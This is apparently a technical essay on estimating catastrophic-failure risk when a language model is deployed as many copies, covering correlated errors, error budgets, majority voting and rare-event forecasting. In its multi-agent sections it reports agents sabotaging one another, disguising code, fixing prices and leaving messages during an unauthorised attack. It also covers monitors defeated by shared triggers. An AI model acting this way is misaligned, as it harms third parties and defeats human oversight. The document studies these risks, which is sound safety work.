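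The effects of earlier episodes can also reach later ones through the world. If a coding agent introduces a subtle fault on Monday, the code it works with on Tuesday may still contain that fault. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the human and the imitator face the same mix of prompts, but Tuesday's prompt depends on which of them worked on Monday. The coupling argument still limits the chance that the two ever diverge, because they face identical prompts until they first differ. The limit on the average number of harms is less secure, because after a divergence the imitator may face situations that the human would never have created. In those situations, both the human's own risk and the gap between the human and the imitator could be larger.

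Some agents also save notes for themselves and read them in later sessions. The notes carry part of the history, along with any drift, past each reset. For an agent like this, the developer should treat a copy's thousand episodes as a single episode of a million tokens.

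## Many copies of one model

The million copies in the running example work at the same time and share the same weights. The union bound applies to them as it does to successive episodes, whether or not their failures are correlated. But the number that fail at once depends heavily on that correlation.

Suppose each of the million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. The failures might be independent, or they might share a trigger, such as a news story that reaches every copy on the same day.

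| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten or more | 1.1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that all million fail | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |

An operator would see at least one failure on most days if the copies failed independently. If a shared trigger caused the failures, every copy would fail on the same day, about once every 2,700 years on average. Both cases satisfy a guarantee that each copy fails on at most one day in a million, so the operator can't use the guarantee to tell them apart.

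For a harm that one copy can do alone, such as deleting a customer's database, the average rate is the important number. It determines the expected number of harms, and correlation between copies can't raise the chance of at least one harm above the union bound.

Other harms occur only when many copies act at once. One copy withdrawing its user's savings has little effect, but a million doing so on the same morning could bring down a bank. The risk of such harms depends on how correlated the copies' failures are, which a per-token bound doesn't cover. If failures are independent, the chance that at least a hundred copies fail on the same day is below 10⁻¹⁵⁸.

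The average failure rate puts a weak limit on how often many copies fail together. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least m copies fail is at most the average number of failures divided by m. With an average of one failure a day, the chance of a thousand or more failures in a day is at most 0.1%. A trigger that hits a random thousand copies on one day in a thousand reaches this limit, even though each copy fails on only one day in a million. If a harm needs a thousand copies to fail together, this trigger is a thousand times as likely to cause it on a given day as the trigger that hits every copy.

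Each copy samples its tokens independently, so copies that don't communicate fail independently once the weights and prompts are fixed. Any correlation comes from the weights they share and, often, a shared part of the prompt. Let q(x) be the chance that the model fails on prompt x. If m copies receive the same prompt, the chance that they all fail is the average of q(x)^m over prompts. If q(x) is one in a million for every prompt, two copies fail together with probability one in a trillion. If q(x) is 1 for one prompt in a million and 0 for the rest, they fail together with probability one in a million. A limit on the average gap between human and imitator constrains only the average of q(x), which is one in a million in both cases.

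### One training run for every copy

A learning guarantee such as the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues contains two probabilities. One is the risk of harm in an episode, which applies to every episode of every copy. The other is δ, the chance that the limit on that risk is wrong, which applies only once because the developer trains only once. The copies are all the same model, so with δ = 0.01 there is at most a 1% chance that all million copies exceed the limit, and otherwise none of them do.

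This gives a third way to reach the same average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has gone wrong, in which case each copy fails on one day in 10,000, and otherwise no copy ever fails. Each copy's overall chance of failing on a given day is again one in a million. But the chance of ten or more failures on the same day is about 1%, roughly 90,000 times higher than with independent failures. The failures also recur, so an operator who sees one should expect about a hundred a day until somebody withdraws the model.

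Under the theorem, the number of recordings needed grows slowly as δ shrinks. With a million candidate policies, reducing δ from 1% to one in a billion takes less than twice as many recordings. But δ covers only bad luck in the recordings, not the chance that the theorem's assumptions are false, the training code has a bug or someone has tampered with the data. A developer who puts the chance of such a failure at 1% has to count that 1% in full, however small δ is.

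The earlier two-lever example has the same kind of common cause, because every copy inherits the same guess about which lever to pull. If ten emergencies occur during deployment, there is a 50% chance of ten harms and a 50% chance of none. If a separately trained model handled each emergency with its own guess, the chance of at least one harm would rise to 99.9%, and the chance of ten would fall to 0.1%.

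A developer could therefore reduce the risk of mass failure by training several models. Suppose there are ten models with 100,000 copies each, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is 10⁻²⁰, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single model. Training several models is safer if the harm requires most of the copies, but riskier if a single copy can cause it. The reduction in mass failure also depends on separately trained models having independent flaws.

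### Do separate systems make separate mistakes?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at the same time. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions do fail independently by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

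The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never discussed the work had made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a line.

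Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed together 429 times in a million, compared with a predicted 115. Most of the faulty programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by removing isolated mistakes, though it did not remove the shared circle error. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the others failed about 416 times each on average.

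Language models also often choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

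Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, where rejection by every firm is a harm that no single firm can cause. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by its model. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. Part of this difference is legitimate, since any good judge would reject a clearly unsuitable applicant.

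A more recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the chance that all models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the average rate at which pairs fail together predicted 2.6%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. Still, the result is consistent with a small set of problems that trigger failures across models, which studying models two at a time wouldn't reveal.

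### Correlation between copies of the same model

The studies above compare different models or configurations, but copies of one model have more in common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured this by sampling programs repeatedly from each of twelve models. They calculated how much a majority vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would give. That share was 44% for groups that mixed models, 27% for groups of three programs from the same model, and 24% for groups of five from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, and the difference between same-model and mixed pairs was also wider there. Rare dangerous situations may well resemble edge cases more than they resemble ordinary work.

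Copies don't all behave identically, though, because their tokens are sampled at random. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It is 0 if runs are independent and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. On one set of agent tasks, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model.

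If a failure has average probability p and the intraclass correlation is ρ, a second run of a task that has just failed will fail with probability p + ρ(1 − p). If the lowest value, 0.30, also applied to a one-in-a-million harm, then once one copy had caused the harm, a second copy facing the same situation would cause it with a probability of about 30%. Nobody has measured whether it does. These correlations come from ordinary mistakes, and the correlation for a rare harm could be much closer to either extreme in the table.

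Copies also make similar choices when there is no right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task ten times and found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87. They varied more in details such as search terms and the wording of messages, with an average of 0.69. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case where 30 agents started building a game at the same time and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

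In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, with each agent checking up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A single agent doing this might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because their tasks and histories will differ and they won't all be the same model.

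It would be very hard to establish that copies fail independently at the rates that matter for catastrophes. Confirming that two systems with one-in-a-million failure rates fail together only once in a trillion runs would take trillions of runs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

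### Copies that read one another's work

So far the copies have worked separately, so one copy's departure from human behaviour affects only its own episode. If copies read one another's output, one departure can change the input to all the others.

Suppose 1,000 copies each write 1,000 tokens, with a gap of one in a million per token. If they work separately, each copy has at most a 0.1% chance of departing from what the human would write, so on average at most one copy does. If they all read the same notes, one copy's departure can leave all 1,000 reading text that no human team would have written. The chance that at least one copy departs during the team's million tokens can be as high as 63%. The coupling argument treats everything after the first departure as possible harm, so its limit on each copy's chance of harm rises from 0.1% to 63%.

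This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that developers measured the gap on records of human teams working in the same way. Ordinary human text contains no notes written by 999 copies of the person reading them. The copies may therefore be in unfamiliar contexts from the start, where a gap measured on human text doesn't apply.

How far a mistake spreads depends on how many copies read it and how readily they follow it. If k copies read a harmful suggestion and each follows it and passes it on with probability r, then each failure produces kr more on average. When kr is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total. When kr is above 1, it can spread through much of the team. With 999 readers, that takes an r of only about one in a thousand. The average loss on human text isn't a measurement of r, and language models' tendency to continue a pattern of mistakes suggests that r may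 not be small. (If the copies answer parts of one larger question, their errors can also multiply, which is why Christiano wanted the excess risk per call to be near 1/N for N calls.)

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents divided up the work and exchanged notes through a shared database. None had internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can reject a false proof before other agents build on it, whereas most advice and plans can't be checked that way.

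Several experiments have produced behaviour that appears only in groups. In one, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, locked accounts and disguised their own code. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

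Milder conflicts of interest also cause problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks such as ordering food for a group or sharing a computing budget. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Tests of a model working alone would miss such problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise argues that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

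*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) also discusses a case from outside planned experiments, in which agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another during an unauthorised attack on another company. At least one gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson writes that misbehaviour can become common either by spreading from agent to agent or because a feature of a shared environment, such as a file they all open, triggers it in many agents at once. He cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

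These experiments and incidents show that groups of copies reach situations that no record of one person at work would contain. They don't show what a pure imitator would do, because all the agents had further training after imitation.

### Would many imitators restrain one another?

In the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's draft, a defender of their conclusion argued that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become nearly all-powerful overnight. The defender reasoned that new inventions have usually spread through the whole economy, so an imitator trying to take control would have to overcome all the other imitators as well as the humans.

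The objector replied that this would make imitators safe because they were weak, not because they had human motives, and doubted that weakness would be enough in the long run. AI systems could also collectively displace people without any one system taking over, much as industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. The defender compared this with generational change, in which people born after 1960 are gradually taking over the world's resources without greatly endangering those born earlier. The objector thought the young do pose some risk to the old, for example by voting to cut medical spending or to tax accumulated wealth.

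The argument for restraint works best when one copy fails and the rest don't. Suppose a working copy attempts something harmful in one episode in 10,000, and a second copy that watches it misses one attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, harm gets through in one episode in a million. But if half of the worker's failures come from a trigger that also disables the watcher, harm gets through about 50 times as often. If a trigger affects every copy, no copy is left to intervene. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor always be a different model, ideally from a different family. This should help, although the studies of correlated errors suggest that different models also share many weaknesses.

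Evidence about how copies treat one another is mixed. The translation experiment shows that identical weights don't make agents cooperate when their instructions conflict. But in another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. Without one, they still matched prices by reading the public listings, so competition didn't restrain them as it should have. Anderson also notes that there is no evidence that any agent in the attack tried to stop or report the others, perhaps because those that saw the messages were already misbehaving.

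No human demonstration shows how a million coordinated copies would behave, because nobody has ever had to make a decision while a million exact copies of themselves faced the same choice. This is a deeper problem for the safety argument. Cohen and Hutter can point out that no individual has ever taken control of humanity, but groups have taken control of countries. Large human organisations do appear in the training data, but their members differ, and some refuse orders or warn outsiders.

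Many copies of a model can be dangerous together even if the model perfectly imitates one safe person. Suppose one person in ten withdraws their savings when a rumour spreads about a bank. A million different people would then make 100,000 withdrawals, which the bank might survive. But if the demonstrator is someone who would withdraw, a million copies of the model would make a million withdrawals, even though the distance between demonstrator and imitator is zero and no single withdrawal counts as a harm.

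An imitator of the whole population would avoid this if each copy had a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing. The model would have to preserve the variety of human behaviour, but Anthropic finds that its agents often act alike where people would differ. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents specifically to work together, which may reduce the variety further. The agents would then learn to coordinate from that training, and a bound on their distance from a human demonstrator would have no human behaviour to compare their coordination with.

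## The error rate a deployment can afford

A developer who has decided how much risk is acceptable can run the bounds backwards to find the error rate they require. Let F be the failure budget, the total probability of harm that the whole deployment is allowed. If the deployment runs M episodes and writes N tokens in all, the union bound keeps the risk within the budget as long as

M · P(B) + N · ε ≤ F,

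where P(B) is the human's risk per episode and ε is the largest total variation distance at any token.

The human's risk can use up the budget even if the imitator makes no errors. With a budget of 1% and the running example's billion episodes, a human who causes the harm in one episode in 100 billion uses all of it. If the human never causes the harm, the whole 1% is left for the imitator's errors over the trillion tokens, so ε can be at most 10⁻¹⁴.

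For KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality requires √(Nκ/2) ≤ F, so the divergence per token, κ, can be at most 2F²/N, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats. Because F is squared, a budget ten times smaller requires a κ a hundred times smaller. This calculation sums the divergence over the whole deployment before applying Pinsker's inequality. Applying the inequality to each episode and then summing a billion results would require a κ of 2 × 10⁻²⁵. If the human is the first argument of the KL divergence, the earlier bound of 1 − e^−KL for a harm that the human never commits allows a larger κ of 10⁻¹⁴, the same as for ε.

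A developer might instead accept 10% more harm than people would cause doing the same work. The multiplicative bound then requires (1 + ε)^T ≤ 1.1, where ε now limits the ratio of probabilities. For episodes of 1,000 tokens, ε must be at most about 10⁻⁴, however many episodes there are. That is far larger than 10⁻¹⁴, but the limit must hold for every possible token in every context, including tokens that the human almost never writes.

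The table gives each limit for four amounts of text. For one copy's year, it uses the fastest version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which writes up to 300 tokens a second, according to 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, an account of the company's developer conference. A copy running day and night at that speed would write 9.5 billion tokens a year. (Each copy in the running example writes only a million, which would take less than an hour.)

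| | Tokens | ε for a 1% budget | κ for a 1% budget, through Pinsker | Excess ratio for 10% more harm than humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| A long agent run, as one episode | 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One copy's year, in 1,000-token episodes | 9.5 billion | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| The whole deployment, in 1,000-token episodes | 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

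### Current volumes

A trillion tokens is no longer a large deployment. The heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), and at that rate would reach a trillion in ten months. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the use of "top companies" at about a trillion tokens a day and Google's total at more than 3.2 quadrillion a month.

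Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June (TMTPost, 2026, *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion*).

| | Time to reach a trillion tokens | ε for a 1% budget over a year | κ through Pinsker |
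|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's heaviest internal user | 10 months | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| A "top company" | 1 day | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Google's APIs | 31 minutes | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| All of Google | 14 minutes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Doubao | 8 minutes | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

These limits are somewhat too strict because companies usually count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and only the written ones give it a chance to act. The totals also cover several models and more than text. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) attributes Doubao's growth mainly to video creation and agents. The counting rules may also differ between sources. CGTN (2026) gives an official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for all of China in March, when Doubao alone had passed 120 trillion. But even if only one token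 in a hundred mattered, Doubao's limit would rise to just about 10⁻¹⁷.

Volumes are also growing quickly. Traffic through Google's APIs rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in a year. The error rate per token would have had to fall more than fourfold to stay within the same annual error budget.

### Comparison with civil aviation

American and European regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which in their guidance means about one in a billion per flight hour. That number also comes from a budget. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. The regulators divided the resulting budget of one accident per ten million flight hours among an assumed hundred ways the systems could fail catastrophically.

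At 300 tokens a second, an hour of writing is about 1.1 million tokens. The running example's limit of 10⁻¹⁴ per token is therefore about one in 90 million per hour, roughly ten times laxer than the aviation standard for a single type of failure. The limit for a year of Doubao's volume is about 6,000 times stricter than that standard.

The difference comes from the amount of use. Processing Doubao's daily volume at that speed would take seven million copies running day and night, or about 61 billion hours of operation a year. If every copy only just met the aviation standard, there would still be about 60 catastrophic failures a year.

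Aviation regulators limit an autopilot's failures, not its differences from a human pilot. An autopilot can hold a course much more steadily than any pilot and still meet those limits. The additive bound, by contrast, counts every difference from the human as possible harm, even an improvement.

### Counting only the dangerous steps

Most tokens can't do irreversible harm on their own. Suppose only one in 10,000 can, because such harm requires a command that deletes, pays or publishes something. The running example then has 100 million critical tokens, and a 1% budget allows each an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

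People could also check these commands before they take effect. At a minute each, 100 million checks would take about 800 people working full time for a year, which is not absurd for supervising a million copies. If the checkers caught 99 out of 100 harmful commands, and caught rare, unfamiliar ones as reliably as ordinary ones, the model's error rate could rise to 10⁻⁸.

The list of critical steps has to be complete, and mistakes everywhere else have to be recoverable. Both conditions are plausible for an agent that can affect the world only through a fixed set of commands, but much less so for a chatbot, which can talk somebody into taking a dangerous dose without any single token being critical.

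Counting only critical steps also loses an advantage of the coupling argument, which requires a small gap only on human-written histories. If harmless departures no longer count, the model will usually reach a critical command after writing a lot of text the human would not have written. The error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ must hold in those situations too, and recordings of the human don't contain them.

### Shortening episodes

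When the risk per token is constant, shortening episodes relaxes the multiplicative limit but doesn't change the additive budget. If the deployment may cause at most 10% more harm than humans would, the allowed excess ratio is about 10⁻⁵ for 10,000-token episodes and 10⁻³ for 100-token episodes.

As before, each harm has to stay within one episode. The human in the comparison must also do the work in the same short pieces, which may make the human less safe. For example, a clerk who sees only one line of a chemical order can't tell whether it came from a hospital or a bomb-maker.

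### Repeating a step and voting

Aircraft designers reach very low failure rates partly by duplicating components. If a flight computer fails once in 30,000 hours, two independent ones will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. A language model can similarly answer the same question several times and take a vote.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go.

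Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. The call contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the position that results. MAKER collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and in the worst case all wrong replies agree. The vote then goes wrong with probability

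eᵏ / (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ).

For replies of normal length, e was around one in 1,000.

| Lead required, k | Error rate per step | Chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 35% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and MAKER made every move correctly. By the same formula, a lead of five would reduce the error rate to 10⁻¹⁵, or a 0.1% risk of an error over a trillion steps. A lead of seven would keep the risk over a year of Doubao's volume within 1%, even if every token were a separate step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so meeting the error requirement by voting takes far fewer resources than improving the model.

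However, the steps have to be short. According to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive, the total cost would be about 2.7 times as high if each call had to produce 1,000 moves, and 22,000 times as high if it had to produce 10,000, because two long answers almost never agree in every detail.

Voting can also fail when the replies share an error. Suppose that at some step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer then wins the vote 77% of the time if the required lead is three, and 98% of the time if it is ten. So voting can't bring the error rate below the share of steps at which the model's most common answer is wrong. If that share is one in a million, a trillion steps will contain about a million wrong decisions, whatever lead the system requires. MAKER's perfect run doesn't rule out a share that high, because a run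 of that length would avoid every such step about a third of the time.

Before the main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence that errors are independent. With about ten errors per run, they would have had a 35% chance of finding no repeated errors even if a step that failed once had a 10% chance of failing again.

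The full experiment did produce shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two replies would be expected to both be wrong at only one or two steps. This happened much more often when replies could run to 2,048 tokens and a program repaired faulty formatting. Once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens, the model was wrong about 10% of the time, often because its reasoning had become confused and circular. MAKER therefore discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of the shared errors.

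One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model read one stack from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top, when the top disk was disk 2. Two wrong answers made the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate answers. If the descriptions had matched, the right answer would have had to beat their combined votes.

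Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, though the studies of correlated errors suggest that different models would still share some mistakes. The voters should also answer without consulting one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies coding theory to networks of agents, excludes debate from its main model because agents' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

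The puzzle was also a favourable case because every position had exactly one correct move and the prompt supplied the strategy. In a preliminary test on multiplication, the system had to break up each problem itself. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Most office work has no single correct next step, so replies would rarely match exactly, and another model might have to judge which ones mean the same thing.

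Voting also suppresses an imitator's rare behaviour, which helps when that behaviour is a mistake. But if one worker in ten would refuse a suspicious order and report it, a perfect imitator of these workers, voting with a lead of three, would do so only 0.14% of the time. The system then no longer closely imitates the human, and its safety depends on whether the human's most common action is safe.

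Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into tiny steps also has safety benefits, because agents that see very little of the task are easier to confine and audit and have fewer opportunities to collude. However, these agents may also see too little to notice that the whole task is harmful.

### How far away are current models?

The best current estimate of the gap between a leading base model and human text is 0.08 nats per token. That is 400 trillion times the limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ that Pinsker's inequality sets for the running example, and 8 trillion times the limit of 10⁻¹⁴ for a harm that the human never commits. More training won't close a gap this large, because under the exponents fitted for Chinchilla in 2022, shrinking it 8-trillion-fold would take about 10³⁸ times as many parameters and 10⁴⁶ times as much text.

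But the measured gap includes harmless differences of style and knowledge, while the required error rate limits only the differences that lead to the harm. If a single forbidden action accounted for the whole 0.08 nats, the model would take that action at nearly 8% of tokens, or more than once in a typical sentence. Real models clearly don't do that, so almost all of the gap must come from other differences.

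A gap 8 trillion times too large therefore doesn't mean that a model is 8 trillion times too dangerous. A developer also couldn't detect a dangerous difference from the loss. A model that took a forbidden action with probability 10⁻¹⁰ at each token would do so about 100 times in the running example's trillion tokens, but its average loss would be only about 10⁻¹⁰ nats higher. That increase is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimated floor, which is a few hundredths of a nat.

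## Measuring failure rates that low

Since a developer can't detect such a small difference from the loss, they have to look for the harmful action itself. The simplest way is to run the model many times and count the harmful episodes. Suppose a share q of all episodes are harmful and the developer runs m independent test episodes. The chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − q)^m, or about e^(−qm). If q is 3/m, that chance is about e⁻³, just under 5%. So after m harmless episodes the developer can be 95% confident that q is at most about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

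A failure budget of 1% for a deployment of M episodes requires q to be at most 0.01/M. Setting 3/m equal to 0.01/M gives m = 300M, so the developer needs to run 300 times as many test episodes as the deployment contains, without a single failure. In the running example, that is 300 billion test episodes.

A company could generate that much text, since 300 trillion tokens is less than two days of Doubao's traffic. Tests for a year of that traffic, however, would take 300 years at the same speed. The company would also have to judge every episode. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless episodes, people have to review 30 million flags, which would take about 250 people a year at one minute per flag. If the judge misses half of the real harms, the company has to run twice as many tests.

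A model that barely meets the budget would fail this test 95% of the time, because it would cause three harms on average during the 300 billion episodes. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model's true failure rate must be about 60 times lower than the budget allows. If the developer accepts one failure during testing, reaching the same confidence takes 474 deployments' worth of tests instead of 300.

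### The same limit for aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Under the rule of three, supporting their standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for life-critical software by statistical testing.

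Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a tester initially treats all small failure rates as equally plausible. After m episodes without failure, the chance of no failure in the next M is about m/(m + M). A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another year without one. For a 99% chance of a failure-free deployment, the program must first run without failure in tests 99 times as long as the deployment.

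Releasing the model gradually doesn't avoid this. If a developer deploys a few copies and adds more as harmless episodes accumulate, the chance of getting from m harmless episodes to 100m without a failure is still one in 100 under the same starting assumption, however many stages there are. Gradual release does limit the damage from repairable harms, because the first failure comes when few copies are running.

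The tester could also start from a more favourable belief. A tester who is already 99% sure that the model never causes the harm has met the 1% budget before running any tests, but the assurance comes from that belief, not from the tests.

A safety target set relative to human performance is no easier to check. Suppose a human causes some harm in one episode in ten million, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the imitator causes it at most 10% more often. If the two rates are equal, the developer needs to observe roughly 600 harms from each, which takes about six billion episodes from each. A person who writes 2,000 page-and-a-half texts a year would need three million years to produce the human episodes.

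### Forecasting from the worst queries

An ordinary test records only whether each output was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. Their method uses m test queries to forecast how high this probability will be for the worst of n deployment queries:

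1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line until the share is 1/n, then convert the score at that point back into a probability.

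The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the surprisal (−log p) of the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The surprisal, which is the negative log of that probability, has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 will elicit a failure 1.7% of the time, and the worst in a billion 45% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

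Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one particular sentence of instructions from the model's token probabilities, without any sampling.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, though the probabilities were mostly tiny.

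They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list may not predict what an agent would do.

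Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because they would need to extend the fitted line only a little further. But with 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores cover only one order of magnitude, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for a billion queries extends the line fitted to those scores by six more orders of magnitude.

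### Making failures common enough to count

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, look for a way to measure the elicitation probability of a single query with less compute. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that makes it less likely to refuse. They then use importance sampling, which means they sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 1/5,000 as likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is one in 10,000.

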